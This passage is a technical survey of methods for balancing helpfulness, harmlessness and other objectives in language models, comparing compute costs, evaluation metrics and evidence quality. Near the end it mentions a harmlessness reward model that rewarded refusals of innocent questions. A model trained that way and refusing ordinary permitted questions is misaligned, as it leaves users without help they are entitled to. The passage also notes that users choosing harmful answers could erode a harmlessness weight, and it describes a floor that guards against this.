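Four answers narrow the weight to a range 0.0625 wide, which contains only one weighting from the usual grid. Training a model at that weighting takes 9.3 GPU hours, compared with 102 for the whole grid. If the questions used thresholds drawn at random between 0 and 1, it would take 30 comparisons on average, instead of four, to get an equally narrow range.

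The advantage grows with the number of objectives. Each answer can at best halve the number of candidate weightings, so ten perfect answers could single out one of the 1,001 weightings for five objectives. The developer would have to choose each pair of options so that the remaining weightings split as evenly as possible between them. A question about helpfulness and humour, with harmlessness equal in both options, doesn't reveal how harmlessness compares with either. In practice the available options may not allow an even split, so the developer may need more than ten answers.

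Real answers are noisy. If a person answers each question correctly 80 per cent of the time, all four answers are right only 41 per cent of the time. A mistake on the first question is the worst, because it puts the user in the wrong half of the range and all later questions stay within that half. Assigning each weight a probability and updating the probabilities after every answer is safer, because later answers can correct earlier ones. At this accuracy, reliably finding the weight that four perfect answers would identify takes at least 14 comparisons on average, even with the best possible questions, by an information-theoretic bound.

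People are also least consistent when two options are almost equally good. Under the comparison formula used to fit reward models, the user in the example would reject the last trade only 52 per cent of the time, because the weighted scores differ by 0.07. A mistake there does little damage because the true weight is close to the threshold, but such unreliable answers make extra questions near the end hardly worth asking. Answers are more reliable when the options differ more, provided that models with such differences exist.

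#### Finding something cheap to compare

These calculations assume that the developer already has options to show. If each option needed its own MORLHF run, the four questions could take eight runs, which would use up most of the saving. A developer with two specialists can instead produce many options by averaging their parameters. The developer can also show pairs of existing responses that the reward models have already scored. This needs no training, but a person may choose a response for its topic or wording, so one choice is weak evidence about which reward weights they prefer.

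Showing a hypothetical front takes even less compute. The developer draws a curve of possible scores, the person picks a point on it, and training aims for that point. But the curve may be wrong. Suppose the developer draws a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with helpfulness first and harmlessness second, and the true front is the invented example front. Someone who picks (0.5, 0.5) could have had the same helpfulness with a harmlessness of 0.94. If they had seen the true curve, they might have preferred a point with more helpfulness, such as (0.72, 0.73). Scores on a chart also don't show what the answers are like, and people find hypothetical trade-offs hard to judge. A curve through a few averaged models, with sample answers at each point, would avoid much of this.

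People can also express their preferences by setting bounds. When a person moves a bound in Chen and colleagues' system, Chen and colleagues treat the new value as a noisy measurement of a fixed ideal bound and assume that options close to the new bound interest the person most.

Treating every change in a deployer's request as noise can be a mistake. Suppose a deployer first asks for a harmlessness of 0.6 and then, after reading some answers, raises it to 0.8. A system that weights both values equally would estimate 0.7. But if the deployer has learned that 0.6 is unacceptable, the latest value should replace the earlier one. Chen and colleagues' case study used treatment plans for three real patients, and in their user study people selected AI-generated images for magazine covers. People can judge an image at a glance, but they have to read many answers to judge a chatbot's harmlessness,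 so they may need more help setting bounds for a language model.

### Learning the mixture from a user's choices

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, infer preferences while the model is in use. They first train a set of specialists, which they call a basis, and then learn from each user's choices how to combine them. For text so far $s$, the combined model is

$$\pi(\text{token}\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token}\mid s)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta'}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k\,Q_k(s,\text{token})\Big)$$

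Here $Q_k$ is the value of a token for specialist $k$, counting what is likely to follow, and $\beta'$ limits how far the mixture can move from the reference model. The form is almost the same as in multi-objective decoding, except that the developer fits the coefficients to data instead of using the user's stated weights, and the fitted coefficients can be negative.

The fitting is simple. As in DPO, each specialist implies a reward for a whole response, $R_k(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_k(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The predicted chance that the user prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

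$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{k}c_k\,\big(R_k(y_1)-R_k(y_2)\big)\Big)$$

This is logistic regression with one coefficient per specialist. Suppose the coefficients are 0.2 for a helpfulness specialist and 0.8 for a harmlessness specialist, and $y_1$ leads by 2 on the helpfulness reward and trails by 1 on the harmlessness reward. The predicted chance that the user prefers $y_1$ is 40 per cent. If the user picks $y_1$, one update with a step size of 0.1 changes the coefficients to 0.32 and 0.74 and leaves the language models unchanged. The prediction for that pair rises to 47 per cent.

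#### What the theory guarantees

Chow and colleagues assume that every reward is a linear function of the features the reference model computes from the text, and that only the most recent $L$ steps of the text matter, which holds for a model with a fixed context window. The assumption about rewards is much stronger, since a user may care about something the model's features capture poorly. If both assumptions hold, the values $Q$ are also linear in those features, so a large enough basis can represent the ideal model for any user.

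They bound how much worse the mixture does than the ideal model for a user with weights $\mathbf{w}$. The bound is the sum of three errors:

- a reward error, which is zero if the sizes of the coefficients are in the same proportions as the user's weights;
- a penalty for negative coefficients;
- a value error, which is zero if the specialists' values combine to give the user's ideal values.

They usually can't all be removed at once. Coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 remove the reward error for a user with those weights, but the values of two specialists don't add up to the values for the combined reward, as in the earlier example where both prefer to start with "Yes" and then continue differently. Coefficients that correct for this bring back some reward error. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their bound stays above zero even with a perfect basis, although they write that the method can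 come arbitrarily close to a tailored model. A separate bound on the divergence between the two models shrinks to zero with a perfect basis, so the remainder in the first bound may come from a loose proof rather than a real loss.

#### Results with simulated users

Chow and colleagues used Gemma 3 models with up to four billion parameters. They compared the mixture with a separate RLHF-trained model for each user, and averaged the results over five new users in each task.

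| Task | Specialists | Share of tailored model's performance | Specialists below which performance fell sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 30 | 83% | 7 |
| Prompts for image generation | 32 | 88% | 5 |
| Sleep coaching | 15 | 72% | 13 |

The mixture also beat parameter averaging, even with tuned averaging coefficients. However, all the users were simulated. In the UltraFeedback task they were reward models that the specialists had not been trained on, and in sleep coaching they were a language model with five different scoring rubrics. A simulated user can give hundreds of consistent answers, which few people would do.

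The last column suggests that much of the 30-specialist basis was unnecessary, since performance on UltraFeedback kept improving beyond seven specialists, but more slowly. The developer also has to train the basis before learning anything about the users. If a specialist takes as much compute as a tailored model, 30 specialists save compute only with more than 30 users, and seven only with more than seven. For the five users in the test, separate models would have taken fewer runs. The method makes sense for a service with thousands of users, because the basis stays the same size and each new user adds only a small regression.

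Serving the mixture may also be slow. Under the theory, each specialist needs only a small adapter on the final layer, so one pass through the rest of the network could serve them all. But in the experiments every layer had adapters, so combining the outputs of 30 such specialists would take 30 separate passes. Chow and colleagues' alternative is to draw tokens from the reference model and accept or reject them, but this becomes inefficient when a user's ideal model differs a lot from the reference.

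A deployer also has to limit what the model can learn from a user. A user who repeatedly chooses harmful answers could push the coefficient of a harmlessness specialist below zero, making the model less harmless than the reference. The deployer can prevent this by setting a minimum for that coefficient, much as a deployer of a conditioned model can restrict the weights.

### Leaving the choice of trade-off to the algorithm

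*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, which trains one model in one run and takes no preference weights from the user. He and Maghsudi, who also worked on MOC, report that PAMA needs about as much compute as ordinary PPO with a single reward.

PPO calculates an advantage $A_i$ for each token, which measures how much better it did on objective $i$ than expected. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero and then chooses the weights that solve

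$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_iA_i\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i=1$$

Finding a direction that improves every objective generally requires comparing gradients with billions of entries. PAMA instead compares one number per objective. Negative advantages count as 0, so the smallest possible sum is the smallest advantage. A token with advantages of 2 and 0.5 counts as 0.5. A token with advantages of 2 and −0.1 counts as 0, so the model learns nothing from it, even if the trade would be good for a particular user.

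Training therefore favours changes that improve every objective and stops when it finds no more. He and Maghsudi prove that it converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small change improves all objectives at once. Every point on the front has this property, but some points off it may have it too. The proof applies to the objective without negative advantages, and it does not show which trade-off the model will reach. That depends on the starting model and the responses it happens to generate, and a deployer who dislikes the result has no weight or floor to adjust.

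The experiments paired answer length with positive sentiment on GPT-2, with humour on GPT-2 XL, and with harmlessness on LLaMA-2-7B. On sentiment, humour and harmlessness, PAMA did better than MORLHF with one fixed weighting, and its training was more stable. But a longer film review can be just as positive as a short one, so these tests provide little evidence about objectives that conflict strongly. PAMA is most attractive for pairs such as helpfulness and correctness, where the conflict rate is low and the front is so short that almost any point on it is acceptable.

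## What the measured costs and scores show

Most papers on these methods report training times, but they use different hardware, data and numbers of weightings. Lee and colleagues measured six methods in the same set-up, using LLaMA-2-7B, BeaverTails and A100 GPUs, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the two objectives.

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 11 | 101.94 |
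| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.78 |
| RiC | 1 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 |

The eleven MORLHF runs took 101.94 hours, or 9.27 hours each. Two runs at that rate take 18.53 hours, which is exactly the figure for rewarded soups, and MAESTRO takes slightly less time than one run. For these three methods, training time is roughly proportional to the number of runs. RiC and Panacea, like MAESTRO, train a single model, but they need extra stages or extra passes through the data.

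### One weighting takes as long as the whole front

A developer who knows the right weighting in advance can train one specialist in 9.27 hours, while MAESTRO covers the whole front in 8.95 hours, so at this scale knowing what users want saves almost no training time. In the earlier example, asking a user four questions cut training from 102 hours to 9.3, but only because the alternative was a separate run for every weighting.

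That knowledge can still lead to a better model. Lee and colleagues report each method's lowest weighted score over the eleven test weightings, and the gap between its lowest and highest. Adding the two gives the highest score, which for harmlessness and helpfulness is 2.33 for rewarded soups and 1.92 for MAESTRO. Rewarded soups almost certainly gets its highest score at one end of the range of weightings, where the averaged model is just one of the two specialists. A deployer who wants that weighting would therefore get a better model from one ordinary run than from MAESTRO, for about the same compute. For humour and helpfulness, rewarded soups has a smaller lead, 2.35 to 2.19.

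In the middle of the front, a steerable model can beat a specialist. Karouzos and Aletras trained specialists at five weightings. With equal weights on Qwen3.5-9B, their best specialist scored 5.040 on helpfulness and 7.747 on harmlessness, while the steerable LambdaMix scored 5.586 and 8.487. Training on many weightings probably doesn't explain the lead, since LambdaMix did slightly better when its weights stayed equal throughout training.

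The limited capacity of a single model is one reason advance knowledge could be more valuable. Lee and colleagues' theory assumes that one conditioned model can come within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable score at every weighting. Based on the scores above, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.40 for harmlessness and helpfulness, and it could grow when the same parameters must store more kinds of behaviour.

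More objectives could also make a single run insufficient. If training at one weighting did nothing for the others, a model with uniformly drawn weights would need about 30 GPU hours with two objectives, 99 with three and 1,100 with five to give the region with a first weight of at least 0.7 as much training as one specialist gets. If training transferred perfectly between weightings, nine hours would be enough for any number of objectives. The results for two objectives are closer to perfect transfer, at least away from the ends. With three objectives, MAESTRO covered a wider region than the merged models and RiC, but that doesn't show how it compares with specialists.

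Wasted compute matters more for larger models, even if the ratios stay the same. Saving nine GPU hours hardly justifies a series of customer interviews, but if one run takes 10,000 hours, a run that fails because the model has to cover too much wastes far more compute.

### What the hours leave out

In the table, eleven runs take exactly five and a half times as long as two, which suggests that it omits the supervised fine-tuning that comes before reinforcement learning. Including this shared step would lower the ratio. Yang and colleagues do seem to include it. Their five MORLHF runs took 1,477.1 hours and their two specialists took 622.7, which implies about 285 hours per run plus 53 hours common to both totals. The first fine-tuning stage of RiC took 54.0 hours, close to those 53.

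Neither table includes the training of reward models, because both groups used existing ones. A developer with an unusual objective has to collect comparisons and train a reward model for it. This work depends on the number of objectives, not the number of weightings, so it takes the same effort whether the developer wants one trade-off or all of them.

The measured costs also leave out the search for good settings. Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates for Panacea. For MO-ODPO, they varied the learning rate, the distribution of weights and the strength of the KL penalty. A full grid of those values has 18 combinations, and 18 nine-hour runs would take longer than all eleven MORLHF runs. Bone Soups depends heavily on $\beta$, the share of each backbone's reward that comes from its main objective. The front collapsed at some values, especially at 0.6, which Xie and colleagues had suggested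 as the best. A developer who started there would have to train two more models.

The hours also exclude the compute for serving users. MAESTRO adds about 60 words of instructions to every question, and MORLHF requires the deployer to store eleven models. Both requirements are small compared with the extra forward passes needed by methods that combine predictions.

### How the baseline sets the percentage saved

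Yang and colleagues say that RiC needs only about 10 per cent of MORLHF's GPU hours, but Lee and colleagues' table gives 20 per cent. Such percentages fall as the baseline includes more weightings, so the table in this section shows them recalculated for baselines of eleven runs and of one run. It also includes figures from Gu and colleagues' tests of ParetoHqD.

| Experiments | MORLHF runs | Hours per run | RiC hours | As reported | Against eleven runs | Against one run |
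|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiC | 5 | 295 | 153 | 10% | 5% | 52% |
| ParetoHqD | 5 | 455 | 132 | 6% | 3% | 29% |
| MAESTRO | 11 | 9.3 | 20 | 20% | 20% | 217% |

The increase from 10 to 20 per cent arose because each MORLHF run in the MAESTRO experiments was very short compared with RiC, probably because of the datasets. BeaverTails has about 30,000 training prompts and Anthropic-HH about 160,000, so one pass of reinforcement learning is roughly five times shorter on BeaverTails. Lee and colleagues kept RiC's original schedule of 20,000 steps in the first stage, so that stage did not get shorter with the smaller dataset. The number of weightings cannot explain the increase, since the MAESTRO experiments had the larger baseline, which should have made RiC look better.

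The last column gives the relevant comparison for a developer who needs a single trade-off. RiC would take about half as long as a MORLHF run in one set-up and twice as long in another.

### When a larger hypervolume serves users worse

Hypervolume depends on the reference point, which Lee and colleagues derive from the results. For each objective, they take the lowest score of any method at any weighting and subtract a tenth of the range. A method's hypervolume therefore depends on which other methods are in the comparison.

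Suppose one method produces models A and D from the four-model example, with (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores of (9, 2) and (2, 9), and a second method produces a single model that scores (6, 6). The lowest score is 2 and the range is 7, so the reference point is (1.3, 1.3). A and D dominate an area of 10.3, and the single model dominates 22.1. If a third method is added whose only model scores (−1, −1), the reference point moves to (−2, −2), and the areas become 72 for A and D and 64 for the single model. Adding the third method reverses the ranking of the first two, even though their models are the same.

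A user who weights both objectives equally gets a score of 5.5 from A or D and 6 from the single model, so the set with the larger hypervolume in the comparison of three methods serves this user worse. The same is true for any weight on helpfulness between 0.43 and 0.57. If the deployer also refuses to serve a model with a harmlessness score below 5, it cannot use A, but A still contributes 28 of the 72 units.

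### Weighting the scores by demand

A deployer who knows what users want can use expected utility instead. Let $p_k$ be the share of users with weight vector $\mathbf{w}_k$, and $\pi_k$ the model or setting that those users get. The average user's weighted score is

$$U=\sum_k p_k\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_{k,i}\,J_i(\pi_k)$$

If users' preferences are spread evenly over the usual eleven weightings, A and D together score 7.4 and the single model scores 6. If 90 per cent of users want equal weights and the rest are split evenly between helpfulness weights of 0.1 and 0.9, A and D score 5.8 and the single model still scores 6. Trade-offs that nobody wants have a share of zero, so they add nothing to the score. This measure also needs no reference point.

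Lee and colleagues report this quantity for evenly spread preferences and call it "inner product". On Reddit summaries, Panacea had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods, 0.79, but the highest inner product, 0.670. MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume, 1.48, and an inner product of 0.604. Panacea's weighted scores ranged from −0.62 to 2.52 and MAESTRO's from −0.28 to 1.87, so the better choice depends on how many users want the weightings on which Panacea scores well.

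Expected utility assumes that users judge by a weighted sum and that a one-point gain in score matters equally to all of them. Because it is an average, it can also hide a badly served minority, so the deployer should check the lowest score among the weightings that people request. The share of users who request each weighting may change after release, but if the test covered enough weightings, the deployer can recalculate expected utility for several plausible sets of shares without retraining.

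### Whether the model follows the requested weights

A method can produce an excellent Pareto front and still give users the wrong part of it. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Beyond Compromise* for their own method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), a variant of MORLHF that takes one weight vector per training run.

It addresses a problem with weighted sums in PPO. Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness. With equal weights these cancel out, and the model learns nothing from the token. PLC reduces the objection of the losing objective when the others gain. It multiplies a negative advantage on objective $k$ by

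$$m_k=\frac{2}{1+e^{S_k/\tau}}$$

where $S_k$ is the combined advantage of the other objectives, if positive, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the objection shrinks. With two objectives, $S_k$ is simply the other objective's advantage. At $\tau=0.5$, the value in Tan and colleagues' list of settings, $m_k$ is 0.24 and the total becomes $0.5-0.5\times0.24=0.38$, so the model makes the token more likely. They argue that accepting such losses for a while lets training cross a dip on the way to a better trade-off.

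The leniency also weakens the effect of the user's weights. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, the ordinary total for this token is −0.6, which strongly discourages it. PLC raises the total to 0.01, so training no longer discourages the token.

Tan and colleagues nevertheless report good control. Their measure, preference compliance, is the average cosine similarity between the weight vector and the vector of rewards:

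$$\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|\,\|\mathbf{J}\|}$$

Compliance equals 1 when the rewards are in the same proportions as the weights. PLC's compliance stayed above 0.9, but a model that ignored the weights and always scored the same positive amount on both objectives would get 0.90 on the six weightings tested. Compliance also doesn't measure quality, since reward scores of (0.1, 0.1) and (3, 3) give the same result. Adding a constant to one reward model's scores changes compliance even though the answers stay the same.

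Karouzos and Aletras use a more natural check. They raise an objective's weight in steps of 0.1 and count reversals. A reversal is a step at which the objective's average score falls. Each objective has ten steps, so a model whose scores fluctuated at random would have about five reversals. On the safety task with Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix had one reversal for helpfulness and none for harmlessness, while the prompt-conditioned model had three and two. A model whose scores never changed would also have none, so the count is informative only together with the range of scores. The count also treats a negligible drop the same as a large one.

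A deployer could instead check whether users would be better off with a setting they did not request. LambdaMix scored 5.501 on helpfulness and 8.622 on harmlessness at a helpfulness weight of 0.4, and 5.586 and 8.487 at 0.5. A user who weights the two equally gets an average of 7.04 from the 0.5 setting, which is meant for them, and 7.06 from the 0.4 setting. This loss is tiny, and the weights don't refer to these raw scores because LambdaMix rescales rewards during training. A larger loss would show that the model can produce the behaviour a user wants, but at a different setting from the one they requested.

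### How far the evidence can be trusted

Much of the evidence comes from the same few reward models. Lee et al. and Tan et al. both used two small GPT-2-based reward models, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, which Lee et al. credit to Yang et al. The harmlessness model is the one that rewarded refusals of innocent questions, so this fault may have affected several papers that otherwise seem to confirm each other independently.

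Tan and colleagues also had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, score answers to 500 prompts from 0 to 10. Their two specialists show how much the choice of judge matters:

| Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic-HH | Cautious specialist | Helpful specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, reward model | −0.35 | 1.91 |
| Helpfulness, DeepSeek | 3.57 | 5.79 |
| Harmlessness, reward model | 1.12 | −1.23 |
| Harmlessness, DeepSeek | 8.71 | 8.47 |

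Both judges scored one specialist much higher than the other on helpfulness. On harmlessness, the reward model's scores for the two differed widely, but DeepSeek's differed by only 0.24, which could be chance with 500 answers. By DeepSeek's scores, there is hardly a trade-off between these two specialists, and most deployers would choose the more helpful one. DeepSeek's scoring may be too lenient, or most of the prompts may have been too innocuous to reveal harm. But if DeepSeek's scores are accurate, much of the front on this dataset exists only in the reward model's scores.

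The humour objective is doubtful as well. Lee and colleagues note that its classifier favours brief, casual replies over long explanations, so humour and helpfulness may conflict largely over length. Both they and Tan and colleagues also limited answers to 128 tokens, which makes it hard to judge a thorough answer. The tests of LambdaMix on school mathematics are stronger in this respect because a program can check the final number against the correct one.

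Most comparisons come from researchers testing their own method, and rankings change from paper to paper. Yang and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and Gu and colleagues all found RiC better than rewarded soups, but Lee and colleagues found it clearly worse. Lee and colleagues wrote their own versions of Panacea and MO-ODPO because they found no code that would run in their set-up. They also tested Bone Soups without its extrapolation step, which reaches weightings outside the range of the backbones. They had good reason to omit it, since the published code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set, but the omission may have narrowed the front they measured for Bone Soups.

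Few papers show how much results vary when the same training is repeated. Lee and colleagues report five random seeds, while Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model once. Tan and colleagues report uncertainty across test answers, not across repeated runs. When they varied $\tau$ on humour and helpfulness, the sum of the two rewards was 2.72 at $\tau = 0.05$, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1. The method gives no reason to expect a dip in the middle, so much of this may be variation between runs. If so, a small lead in hypervolume from a single run is very weak evidence that a method is better.

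The experiments are also narrow. Most models have seven to nine billion parameters, and the largest, in the LambdaMix tests, has 27 billion. None of the experiments uses more than three objectives, although the share of compute spent on unwanted trade-offs becomes extreme only with four or five.

These experiments provide even less information about demand. Yang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and Karouzos and Aletras all chose the test weightings themselves, mostly at even intervals, and did not measure which trade-offs real users would pick. A deployer has to find the shares $p_k$ elsewhere. A product with a visible setting could record what people select, but many users never change the default, and leaving it alone doesn't show that they prefer it.
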